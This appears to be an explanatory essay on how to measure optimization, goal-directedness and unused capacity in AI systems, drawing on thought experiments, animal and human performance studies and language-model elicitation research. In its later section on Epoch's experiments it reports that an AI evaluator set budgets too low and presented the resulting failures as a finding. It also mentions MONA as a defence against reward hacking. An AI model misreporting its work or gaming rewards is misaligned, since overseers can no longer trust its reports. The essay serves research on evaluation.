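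The objection is therefore much stronger against attempts to discover an unknown goal than against the ratio for a stated one. The ratio is open to dispute mainly in its estimate of capacity, because choosing different subtasks could change the score. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures may be useful in practice if users make the assumptions clear and apply the measures in suitable settings.

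In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* still listed precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as something mathematicians could contribute. It noted that researchers can meanwhile measure a system's *time horizon*, the difficulty of the hardest tasks it completes about half the time, which had reached about sixteen hours for software tasks by May 2026. Measuring time horizon doesn't require defining a goal, but a short horizon could result from either low capacity or poor use of it.

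### Propensities as ideal bands

Tendencies other than goal-directedness also affect what a system does with its capacity, and a stronger tendency is not always better. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate computers and found that they pursued tasks despite their being unsafe or impossible in 81% of cases on average. Some small models did this in more than 80% of cases but were capable of completing only about a fifth of the tasks.

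Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe capability and propensity with two different curves. Both use the logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when x is 0. The capability curve, which psychologists have long used to analyze tests, is:

Chance of success = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the question and a sets how steep the curve is. The chance of success never falls as capability rises. With a = 1, it is 50% on a question that matches the system's capability, 88% on one two units easier and 12% on one two units harder.

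For a propensity, θ is the strength of the tendency, and each question has an *ideal band* from a lower limit l to an upper limit u:

Chance of success = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

One factor lowers the chance of success when the system has too little of the tendency, and the other lowers it when the system has too much. The constant A makes the chance exactly 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also make the curve steeper for narrow bands, so that the chance is close to 0.5 at either limit. If the upper limit is infinite, no amount of the tendency is too much, and the formula becomes the capability curve.

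Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. A reckless system takes the chance at $500 and a timid one takes the $10, even if both can do the arithmetic. They place the ideal band for risk aversion between −3 and 1. With a basic steepness of 1, the chance of choosing correctly is 100% at a risk aversion of −1, about 54% at 1 and about 4% at 3.

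They estimated four propensities in twelve language models: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and willingness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Each test set had about 250 easy questions, so that wrong answers would mostly reflect the propensity rather than a lack of ability. Instructing a model to lean one way usually moved the estimate in that direction, although a few models barely responded on some propensities.

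Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They trained predictors on the abilities each question required, with and without information about its ideal bands, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (guessing gives 0.5). On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, adding information about readiness to answer raised the average score by about 0.02, from roughly 0.68 to 0.69.

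On six existing benchmarks not designed around propensities, the gain was 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark left out of its training, and ten of the twelve models showed an improvement. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015 and could have been due to chance. These gains are small, but the tests consisted of short questions with correct answers, where ability matters most. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, where a system has more freedom in how it uses its abilities.

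## How the measures score idle, myopic and non-agentic systems

A system that does nothing can still earn optimization power. When the idler leaves the eight-button panel alone, chance still picks an outcome, so it scores as much as it would by pressing at random. The eight outcomes' scores run from 3 for the best outcome through 2, 1.42, 1, 0.68, 0.42 and 0.19 to 0 for the worst. The idler's expected score is their average:

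3 − log₂(8!) / 8 ≈ 1.09 bits

The average rises with the number of outcomes but never exceeds about 1.44 bits. But scores for separate tasks add up, so an idler that does nothing on 100 panels scores about 109 bits, slightly more than a worker that gets the 8 on 36 panels. A fair comparison subtracts the score a system would have got by doing nothing. The idler then scores 0 and the worker 1.91 bits per panel.

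After this correction, the outcome measure gives every inactive system on the panel the same score. The other measures can give them different scores, because systems may be inactive for different reasons.

### Reasons for doing nothing

The ordinary idler does nothing until asked, and the stubborn idler declines every request. Only the ordinary idler gets credit under universal intelligence, but both get it under the conditional analysis and empowerment. The ordinary idler's goal-directedness towards a high outcome is 0 before a request and 1 afterwards.

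Other systems wait for a trigger. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an AI agent that starts work once its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It then chooses its own tasks, within limits that rule out payments, publishing and destructive changes. Someone who watched it only during those 30 minutes would not see what it can do.

Universal intelligence counts what a system does after its trigger, but only in proportion to the weight of the environments that supply the trigger. If the trigger were a random 20-bit code, an environment would typically need about 20 extra bits of program to supply it, which would cut the environment's weight by a factor of about a million. The system would score almost as low as the stubborn idler, although anyone who knew the code could make full use of the system.

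A thermostat in a room that is already at the set temperature does nothing because its goal is met. Similarly, a system whose goal is the highest value has no reason to touch a panel that produces the maximum, 8, unless someone presses a button. Pressing at random would average 4.5, so a system that leaves the panel alone has a goal-directedness of (8 − 4.5) / (8 − 4.5) = 1. Its optimization power is 0 because the 8 would have happened anyway. A system that never acts would get the same two scores, so this panel alone can't show whether a system is inactive because its goal is met or because it never acts.

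### Disturbing a system at rest

One way to test whether a system is optimizing is to disturb it and see whether it returns to its target. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so after a disturbance. Flint's example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. Likewise, a team of builders will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

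Opening a window is therefore enough to reveal what the thermostat does. The test also allows for degrees. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a barrier can stop it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint counts the valley with the robot as the stronger optimizing system because it withstands more kinds of disturbance.

We could rewire the eight-button panel after the worker has pressed the best button, so that this button now leads to the 3. The worker traces the wires again and gets the 8, while the jammed button keeps producing the 3. The stubborn idler ignores the change. The test therefore detects optimization that has paused because its work is done, but not a capacity that a system withholds. The ordinary idler also ignores the rewiring, but a different disturbance, a request, would reveal its ability. When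 a system fails to react, the experimenter may only have chosen the wrong disturbance, or one so violent that it broke the system.

Flint also considers how easily a small change could give a system a different target. Altering a few memory cells might make a robot carry a vase to another place, but no similarly small change to a ball would make it roll somewhere else. This comes closer to testing the stubborn idler's capacity, because if its refusal depends on a single setting, changing that setting could make it start working.

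### Language-model agents without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six language models as agents without giving them a task. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each had three runs of ten cycles. The agents could keep notes between cycles and message a human operator, but could not otherwise affect the world.

All 18 agents kept busy. Seven carried out projects, four ran experiments on their own thinking, and seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. One agent using OpenAI's o3 designed an algorithm based on ants' scent trails, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by reading the code. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, and Opus always chose philosophy. But the agents did have a task of a kind, because the prompt had told them that they were made for continuous exploration and must choose something to explore.

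In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found much less activity. They gave ten models, most of them small or fairly old, the files of four imaginary public services, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing. The prompts were open-ended, such as "Do what you want." The agent read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but in 80.3% it wrote no file before running out of turns or time. It produced a file or set itself a task in only 18.7% of runs, compared with 86.0% when the prompt asked for a short summary of the files.

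The agents that Kozachek and Srivastava classed as idle still took actions. Across the whole experiment, agents spent more than a quarter of all turns rereading files. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, which resembles ordinary idling. In 0.8%, it stated that the files should stay as they were. In 51.7%, it wrote nothing and gave neither reason, so its inactivity is harder to classify.

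A more direct prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," made little difference to nine of the models. They mentioned at least one outstanding problem, such as a pending review or a gap in the records, in 59% of runs, but worked on one in only 3.1%. The summary task showed that they could write files, but not that they could have solved the problems they mentioned. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced an older model in this part of the study, worked on a problem in 87% of runs and wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35%. The low activity of the other nine is therefore a poor guide to what newer models do.

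Instructions can also keep an agent inactive. *OpenLife* (2026) reports that self-initiated activity stayed low in a group of long-running agents. Their software's default settings described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals, and the agents tended to stay silent when idle. Even an active agent may achieve little. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) chose its own tasks and solved them well, but sometimes set itself the same task again because it had not recorded finishing it.

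The goal-directedness ratio is hard to apply to these experiments because it needs a stated goal. An evaluator could score the hospital agents on how many outstanding problems they solved, but nobody had asked them to solve any.

### The playground slide

A myopic system does act, but it considers only near consequences. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest, which earns a small reward immediately, or climb, which earns nothing. After climbing, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does. Sliding earns 16 times as much as resting would in the same cycle, and all rewards halve from each cycle to the next. If sliding in the current cycle would earn one unit, the choices over two cycles are:

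| Choice | This cycle | Next cycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest twice | 1/16 | 1/32 | 3/32 |
| Climb, then slide | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Climbing and sliding earns about 5.3 times as much as resting, and the ratio is the same if the agent repeats its choice forever. A learner that picks the action with the highest expected reward in the next cycle will rest, apart from an occasional random climb. Legg and Hutter describe a slightly better learner that climbs because it adds up its estimates for the next two cycles. This learner has higher universal intelligence because many environments reward a little planning.

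An agent may rest because it cannot work out what happens after a climb, or because it knows but gives later rewards little weight. If it values a reward in the next cycle at less than 2/15 (about 13%) of the same reward now, resting is the best choice by its own standard.

The outcome measure gives these agents the same score, because both rest and earn the same rewards. If the impatient agent gives later rewards no weight, the two may behave identically everywhere, and universal intelligence would then also score them the same. If it gives later rewards some weight, the agents will behave differently once those rewards are large enough. For example, an agent that values the next cycle at 10% of the present will climb if the slide yields more than about 0.66 units instead of 0.5, while an agent that can't look ahead will keep resting however large the reward.

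The conditional analysis separates an impatient agent with foresight from an agent without foresight by considering what each would do if it aimed for the highest total. In practice, we could ask the agent which two moves earn the most and reward a correct answer immediately. An agent with foresight should then answer correctly, even if it is impatient.

An agent's goal-directedness score depends on which goal the evaluator chooses. Moving at random for two cycles earns 0.289 units on average, because a random agent climbs at the first step half the time. An agent that could plan but rests twice scores (0.094 − 0.289) / (0.5 − 0.289) = −0.93 if the goal is total reward, and 1 if the goal is immediate reward. If the evaluator doesn't know whether an agent can plan, they would have to estimate that first, because the score depends on the best the agent could do.

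Developers can also make a system myopic on purpose. MONA, a training method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, scores each action only by its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of its future usefulness. The aim is to stop a system from learning multi-step plans that exploit flaws in its reward. On the slide, an overseer who expects climbing to lead to a later reward could award half a unit for it immediately, and a completely myopic learner would then climb. Its success would reflect the overseer's foresight. But the training would not prove that the learner lacks foresight, since a language model might have learned to plan before this training began.

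### Good results without an optimizer

Some systems produce good results without pursuing them. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan uses a bottle cap to object to definitions that compare the world with and without a system. A bottle would probably lose its water without its cap, so on such a definition the cap optimizes for keeping the water in. Filan credits the example to Demski and admits that it is not very compelling. We can predict the cap's behavior more simply by treating it as a rigid object than as an optimizer, so Yudkowsky's requirement that the explanation be short rules it out.

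Filan's liver is a harder case because it is complex and he could not earn money without it, so his bank balance is far higher than it would be if his liver disappeared. It still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance. He concludes that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings, which would also let people recognize an optimizer before running it. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he knew of no definition that did this.

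The jammed button raises the same problem. It scores 3 bits if the default distribution describes a panel with no jam, but 0 if the jam is part of the panel's normal state, because the 8 was then certain. The measure provides no way to tell which default is right.

Flint's test excludes the bottle cap because the water starts inside the bottle and a molecule that escapes does not come back. One of Filan's readers imagined a superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle, which would withstand attempts that would easily remove an ordinary cap. The reader suggested that succeeding across this wider range of conditions distinguishes a real optimizer, an idea close to universal intelligence. Flint accepts that a person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system. But he thinks there is no answer to whether the liver is the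 part that does the optimizing, just as a car's fuel pump is not the part that does the driving.

Comparing the world with and without a system can also give the system too little credit. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well while the master Shin Jinseo stands unseen behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Filan's side would be more likely to win without him, although he is clearly trying to win. A commenter replied that failing to let the master play is a shortcoming if the goal is for Filan's side to win, and that Filan may instead be optimizing for winning by himself. This reply works if Filan knows about the master, but the commenter acknowledged that otherwise the measure must also account for Filan's beliefs.

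### Selection, control and prediction

Demski's distinction in *Selection vs Control* helps describe systems that have only some of the worker's abilities. Tracing the wires and comparing the buttons is selection, and pressing a button is control. The worker does both, the adviser only selects, and the jammed button does neither. A table that lists the best button for each of the eight panels can control an arm without selecting anything, because whoever wrote the table has already done the selecting.

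Demski arranges several controllers by how much they resemble agents. A bottle cap has no sensors and no useful way to act. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it, and a plant resembles a very complex thermostat with no explicit target. A guided missile may use a simple model of the world, though probably without searching through plans. A chess program does search, and putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to make it powerful. Demski resists defining an optimizer as something that searches internally, because that definition would exclude plants.

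Selection and control also need different tests. We judge a selector by how well it chooses among the options in its model, and a controller by what happens in the world. If the adviser has the wrong wiring diagram, it may name the button that is best according to the diagram but bad in practice.

The lookup table matches the worker on the eight panels it covers, but there are 40,320 ways to connect eight buttons to eight outcomes. The worker can handle all of them, while the table averages about 4.5 on the ones it doesn't cover. A broad enough test would therefore distinguish the two without examining the internals of either.

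A language model that only predicts text is harder to score because the result depends on what is measured. It can score highly on its predictions. If the default were to pick one of 1,024 words at random, each correct word would add 10 bits. But on a measure of events outside the text, it would score zero until someone uses its output.

Flint counts a neural network that recognizes faces as an AI system but not an optimizing system, and a pure text predictor seems similar. If someone changes a story halfway through, the predictor continues the changed story and has no tendency to return to the old one. The same model can become part of a controller when a program gives it tools and repeatedly carries out the actions it chooses, as in the experiments with idle agents. The classification therefore applies to the model and the program together.

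### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do not try to settle what a system really is. They compare two ways of predicting it. A *device* follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* chooses actions that serve a goal. Both explanations start with a probability of one half, and each gains or loses according to how well it predicts what the system does:

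P(agent) = probability of the behavior if an agent / (probability if an agent + probability if a device)

Each term averages over many possible agents or devices. To try this out, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid containing walls and four colored balloons. The devices reacted only to their last move and whatever was directly ahead, which allowed about 10¹⁴ different fixed rules. The agents headed for one of the balloons, with some chance of a wrong step. The results imply these odds:

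| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Went in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Followed the walls | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The odds do not measure competence. The triangle that took a needlessly long route had higher odds of being an agent than the one that went straight to its balloon, because its balloon was harder to reach and its longer path provided more evidence.

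The thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple. A system that only reacts can still look like an agent. For example, the *policy network* in the Go program AlphaGo could choose good moves without searching ahead. A full description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its play well. A large lookup table that played equally well would count as an agent for the same reason.

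The test is less useful for detecting unused capacity. "Never press anything" is about as simple as a rule can be, so the stubborn idler looks like a device. The saboteur looks like an agent as long as the possible goals include getting the 1. Filan objects more generally to definitions based on how we predict a system, because someone with its source code can calculate its behavior mechanically. Orseau and colleagues accept that their answer depends on what the observer knows, and call the probability subjective.

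### Who gets credit for the adviser's answer?

Suppose a person who can't trace wires presses whichever button the adviser names. The adviser alone would score 1.09 bits because it leaves the outcome to chance, and the person alone would score the same by pressing at random. Together they score 3 bits. Removing either one would lower the score by 1.91 bits, so crediting each with that full amount would give 3.82 bits in total, twice what they gained by working together. Splitting the gain equally would give each about 0.96 bits, but the measure doesn't require an equal split.

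The default distribution can determine how credit is divided between the adviser and the person, but choosing a default already assumes how to divide it. If the person would have pressed some button anyway, the adviser gets credit for the whole gain. If another equally good adviser was available, removing the first would change nothing, so it would get no credit, as in Filan's Go master example. It is clearer to score the pair as one system and note separately that the adviser found the button and the person pressed it.

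Universal intelligence does not require dividing credit between the adviser and the worker, because it counts naming a button as an action. In environments where someone follows the advice, the adviser receives as much reward as the worker. The adviser's empowerment ranges from 0 bits when it is alone to 3 bits when a person always obeys it. Its skill is the same in both cases, so judging it harmless because it cannot press buttons would depend more on the people around it than on the adviser itself.

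### The verdicts compared

The table shows how the four approaches score each case. The last column uses the goal-directedness ratio, which is undefined when a system's best possible result is no better than chance.

| System | Outcome achieved | Success across environments | Result if it tried | Use of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idler, not asked | 1.09 bits, by chance | Good where a request arrives | Gets the 8 | 0 until someone asks |
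| Stubborn idler | 1.09 bits, by chance | Same as an empty machine | Gets the 8 | 0 |
| Idler waiting for a trigger | 1.09 bits, by chance | Depends on how common the trigger is | Gets the 8 | 0 until the trigger |
| Thermostat at its set temperature | Near 0 if the room would have stayed warm | Low, because its task is narrow | Keeps the temperature | 1 |
| Agent that can plan but rests on the slide | Low | Low where rewards come late | Climbs | −0.93 for total reward, 1 for immediate reward |
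| Agent that cannot plan | Low | Low where rewards come late | Still rests | Unclear, because its best is unknown |
| Adviser, alone | 1.09 bits, by chance | Good where someone follows its advice | Names the best button but cannot press it | No score |
| Jammed button | 3 bits, or 0 if the jam is part of the default | Same as chance | Cannot try | No score |
| Bottle cap | High compared with no cap | Very low | Cannot try | No score |
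| Lookup table for eight panels | 3 bits on those panels | Near chance on other wirings | Does no better than it does now | 1 on those panels |
| Text predictor | High for words, none for outside events | Low unless a program acts on its output | Depends on the task and the prompt | Can be high for prediction, no score for outside events |

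## Can unused capacity be detected? Evidence from animals, people and language models

We know that the stubborn idler can find the 8 only because that is part of the example. With a real system, an observer has to infer ability from behavior, and success is stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability. A system that gets the 8 on five differently wired panels in a row can almost certainly trace wires, since random pressing would get all five about once in 33,000 tries. A system that never presses a button may be unable to find the 8, or may not be looking for it.

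Repeating a test does little to reveal unused ability, because whatever kept the system from using it the first time is probably still there. The experimenter has to change something that would lead the system to use an ability it already has, without giving it a new one. Psychologists used food and money for this long before anyone used prompts.

### Rats that had learned more than they showed

In 1930, Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze once a day and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and went on making many errors. A third group found food only from day 11 onwards. A psychology textbook from Macmillan shows this group's errors dropping sharply on day 12. According to another Macmillan textbook, the third group then did as well as the rats that had found food every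 day.

The timing makes the result convincing. The rats first found the food at the end of their run on day 11, so it could not affect their performance until day 12. They could hardly have learned from a single meal a route that had taken the first group many days to learn, so they must have learned most of it while wandering the maze unfed. The second group shows that eleven days in the maze were not enough by themselves to produce the improvement. Tolman called the effect *latent learning* and thought that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, a teaching handout, credits the experiment with separating what an animal has learned from what it does.

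Many psychologists of the time held that animals learn only through reward, so they looked for one that Tolman had overlooked. The unfed rats had improved slightly before day 11, perhaps because leaving the maze for the home cage was pleasant in itself. This may explain how the rats learned the route, but not why they waited until day 12 to use it. Clark Hull, the leading theorist of learning by reward, eventually moved partway towards Tolman's view. In his 1943 theory, a bigger reward built a stronger habit, but in the 1952 version it made the animal perform the habit more vigorously.

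Other critics doubted that the rats had learned a map, since a rat that had memorized a sequence of turns would improve just as suddenly as one that knew the layout. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but under either one the rats had an ability they had not shown in their behavior.

The experiment is less informative about the second group, which had probably learned about as much as the third, because nobody could confirm this without feeding them. The method also works only if the animal wants the reward. If the rats had not been hungry, food on day 11 might not have changed their behavior, and an experimenter could have concluded that they had learned nothing.

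### What people can do and what they usually do

The psychologist Lee Cronbach made a similar distinction between tests of *maximum performance*, which measure how well people do at their best, and tests of *typical performance*, which measure what they usually do. Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied the distinction to supermarket cashiers in 1988. The stores' electronic registers recorded how fast each cashier worked on ordinary shifts. To measure maximum performance, they asked the cashiers to do their best and timed them on standard loads of shopping.

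The two speeds had a correlation of only 0.14 among new cashiers and 0.32 among experienced ones, so the timed test accounted for about 2% and 10% of the differences in everyday speed. Effort may not explain all of the gap, because everyday speed also depends on the customers and on how busy the store is. But a manager would often have been wrong to predict everyday speed from the timed test, or to treat everyday speed as a cashier's limit.

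Sackett and his colleagues proposed that people perform at their maximum when they know someone is assessing them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep it up only for a short time. *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007) tested this model on 138 people searching the internet for information. Under maximum conditions, people tried harder and persisted longer, and their results depended more on knowledge and skill and less on motivation. We should expect this if the conditions bring out capacity, because once everyone is trying hard, the remaining differences are mostly in ability.

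### Paying people to try harder

Intelligence tests are supposed to measure maximum performance, which requires people to do their best. *Role of Test Motivation in Intelligence Testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) questioned whether people do. It combined experiments, with 2,008 participants in all, in which researchers offered rewards to randomly chosen test-takers. Rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or 9.6 IQ points. An effect that large would mean that ordinary IQ scores seriously understate what many people can do.

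Most of this effect has since disappeared. Warne (2025) explains in *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* that almost a quarter of the data came from a 1978 paper co-written by Stephen Breuning, which reported a larger effect than nearly all the other studies. A US government inquiry had found in 1987 that Breuning fabricated results in other work, and Warne collected evidence that led the journal to retract the 1978 paper too. Without it, the estimate fell to 0.47 standard deviations. Duckworth and colleagues also found strong signs of *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to publish large effects and not small ones. After they corrected for it, the estimate was 0.16, or 2.4 IQ points, and the margin of error included zero. Duckworth and colleagues withdrew the article in May 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025),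 although a second study in it, which followed people over time, did not depend on the bad data.

Warne works for a company that sells an online intelligence test, so he has an interest in the smaller figure. But independent experiments that Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac published in 2022 pointed to an effect of about 2.5 points.

Bates (2025), in *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, argued that effort does not raise scores at all. He gave 500 volunteers a test that involved picturing folded paper, then offered a random half of them £2 for beating their first score by at least one item. The offer led people to say they would try harder, but the estimated effect of effort on their scores was close to zero. A repeat with 1,237 people gave a higher estimate, in which each standard deviation of extra effort was associated with 0.27 standard deviations of extra score, with a margin of error from −0.07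 to 0.62.

That second result does not justify Bates's conclusion, because a range that reaches 0.62 is compatible with a large effect. The range is so wide partly because the £2 bonus changed effort only slightly. Bates essentially estimated the effect of effort by dividing the bonus's effect on scores by its effect on effort, and dividing by a number as small as 0.17 makes any error about six times larger. A bigger bonus might have narrowed the range.

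Bates's work also shows how hard it is to find out whether someone tried. In a first study of 393 people, those who scored higher on the test tended to report more effort afterwards, but the effort ratings participants gave before the test were almost unrelated to their scores. People apparently judge how hard they tried partly by how well they think they did, much as an observer might take a poor result as a sign of low effort.

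Overall, the evidence suggests that adults who volunteer for a short test already score nearly as well as they would for a modest payment. A low score from such a person is therefore fair evidence of low ability. It is much weaker evidence about someone who answers at random to finish quickly, and Warne agrees that such a person will do badly whatever their ability. The cashiers show that the gap between performance and ability can be much larger over weeks of ordinary work, so a small gap in one setting doesn't mean the gap will be small in another.

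### Getting more out of the same language model

Language models are easier to study than rats or people in one respect, because an evaluator can ask identical copies of a model the same question under different conditions, so practice and fatigue do not affect the comparison. Evaluators call the search for conditions that bring out a model's abilities *elicitation*.

The cheapest change is to the prompt. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compares three ways of asking three OpenAI models to solve the same 100 school mathematics problems:

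| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 86% | 88% | 97% |
| A request to reason step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% |
| Strict rules for reasoning | 93% | 97% | 97% |

GPT-4o gained nine points from the strict rules, so it could solve at least nine problems it had missed when given only the problem. The rules did not improve GPT-5's score. On a larger set of 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 96.4% with the simple request and 94.0% with the rules. An evaluator who used only the strict rules on the 100 problems would have concluded that GPT-4o and GPT-5 were equally good, while one who used no instructions would have seen a nine-point gap. No single prompt suits every model, though differences of one or two points on 100 problems mean little.

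*Humains-Junior* (2025) found the same unevenness with questions that test factual accuracy. In its exploratory tests on 100 questions, a prompt with a fixed structure for reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.5% to 85.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 88.3% to 93.3%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at about 74%. GPT-4o had clearly been performing below its capacity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have already reached its limit on these questions, or may have needed a different prompt.

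Tools and supporting software can matter as much as wording, but researchers often change them together with the model. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, as well as a paid professional did. At its launch, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. These newer models also ran in better *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. The older models may therefore have been capable of some of this improvement, and running them in the new scaffolding would show how much.

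### More computation and more attempts

The most thorough recent evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more computation than usual. Evaluators measure this computation in *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A typical test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, allows about 64,000 tokens per attempt, but the researchers allowed 5 million. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they raised the limit from about 1 million to 10 million. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary. On most of the benchmarks, models could also submit up to 999 answers to the same problem.

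Larger budgets raised performance substantially in mathematics, cybersecurity, expert knowledge and command-line tasks, and less elsewhere. Newer models scored higher with large budgets and solved harder tasks, so a test with a small budget can hide some of the progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues compare such a test to examining a human expert under severe time pressure.

Some of this help could let a model succeed without the ability the test is meant to measure. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, the model learned after each submission whether it was right. On the eight-button panel, someone who presses at random, is told after each failure and never repeats a button will get the 8 within eight presses without being able to trace a wire. The researchers left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where elimination would be easiest. The other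 half of the runs gave no feedback, and the comparison showed that feedback mattered most on that exam and on a set of software problems.

Several attempts can help even without feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 88.0% of the tasks on one benchmark in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The model could therefore do about eleven of every twelve tasks that it failed the first time. But a four-attempt score counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, so it does not show that the model could have told which attempt to submit.

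Further training can bring out more than any prompt, but it can also teach a new skill. *Humains-Junior* describes a 3.8-billion-parameter model that reached about GPT-4o's level of factual accuracy after its developers trained it to follow a reasoning structure. The model may already have had this ability, or the training may have created it. The speed of the change can help distinguish the two, as it did with the rats, but a single score at the end of training does not show that speed. The breadth of the change can help too. Wang and Xu's small Qwen model learned to wait in the ball game but not elsewhere, which looks more like a new habit than a general skill that training had brought out.

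### When evaluators can stop looking

Evaluators have no measurement that shows when a model has reached its limit. The usual sign is a plateau, where more tokens or more attempts no longer raise the score. A plateau is useful evidence, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that the test itself can cause one, for example through a time limit, a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of long texts. Long runs can even make some models perform worse. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator has seen only part of what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that work on any benchmark, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can bring out.

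Evaluators can match their effort to the resources of the users they are concerned about. Scores at a high budget indicate what a well-funded organization could achieve, and scores at a low budget indicate what almost anyone could. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve of performance against computation. This is a workable standard for a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but it measures only what certain people could get the model to do this year. The model may be capable of more, since somebody may find a better method next year.

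A very high score can also leave the limit of a model's ability unknown, because a test cannot show how far that ability extends beyond the test's hardest question. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. After scores like these, evaluators need harder tasks, which take longer to write and grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

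### Relying on the first attempt

The research group Epoch AI grades models on its own staff's work, using the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

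Relying on a first attempt seems like a failure to use capacity. A person who hands in a first draft can often write a better second one, and models in the block-stacking study took too few measurements although they could have taken more. The gains that McFadyen and colleagues got from repeated submissions also suggest that models can often do better than their first answer.

But another attempt helps only if the model can identify the better one. On the eight-button panel, a system that cannot rank the buttons it inspects does no better than one that presses at random, even if it inspects all eight. Epoch's models seem to have had this kind of problem, because they preferred their own output to better human work. Someone who thinks a weak draft is good has no reason to write another, and may choose the wrong one after writing several.

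*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a similar case from a pilot experiment in an earlier round of Epoch's tests. GPT-6 Astra, which had to evaluate other models, set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Astra may well have been able to identify the low budget as the cause if someone had asked why so many answers were missing. If so, it had the relevant knowledge but did not use it unprompted. Evaluators would still disagree about whether to call that a lack of capacity, because noticing that something needs checking is itself a skill.

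Three changes to the research tasks would help to separate these explanations:

| Change | If the work gets much better | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes several drafts and a person picks the best | The model can produce better work than it hands in | More drafts alone are not enough |
| The model writes several drafts and picks one itself | It can also recognize better work | If a person's choice did help, the model's judgment is the weak point |
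| A person points out the faults and the model revises | It can repair faults once it knows about them | It probably cannot repair them, even with help |

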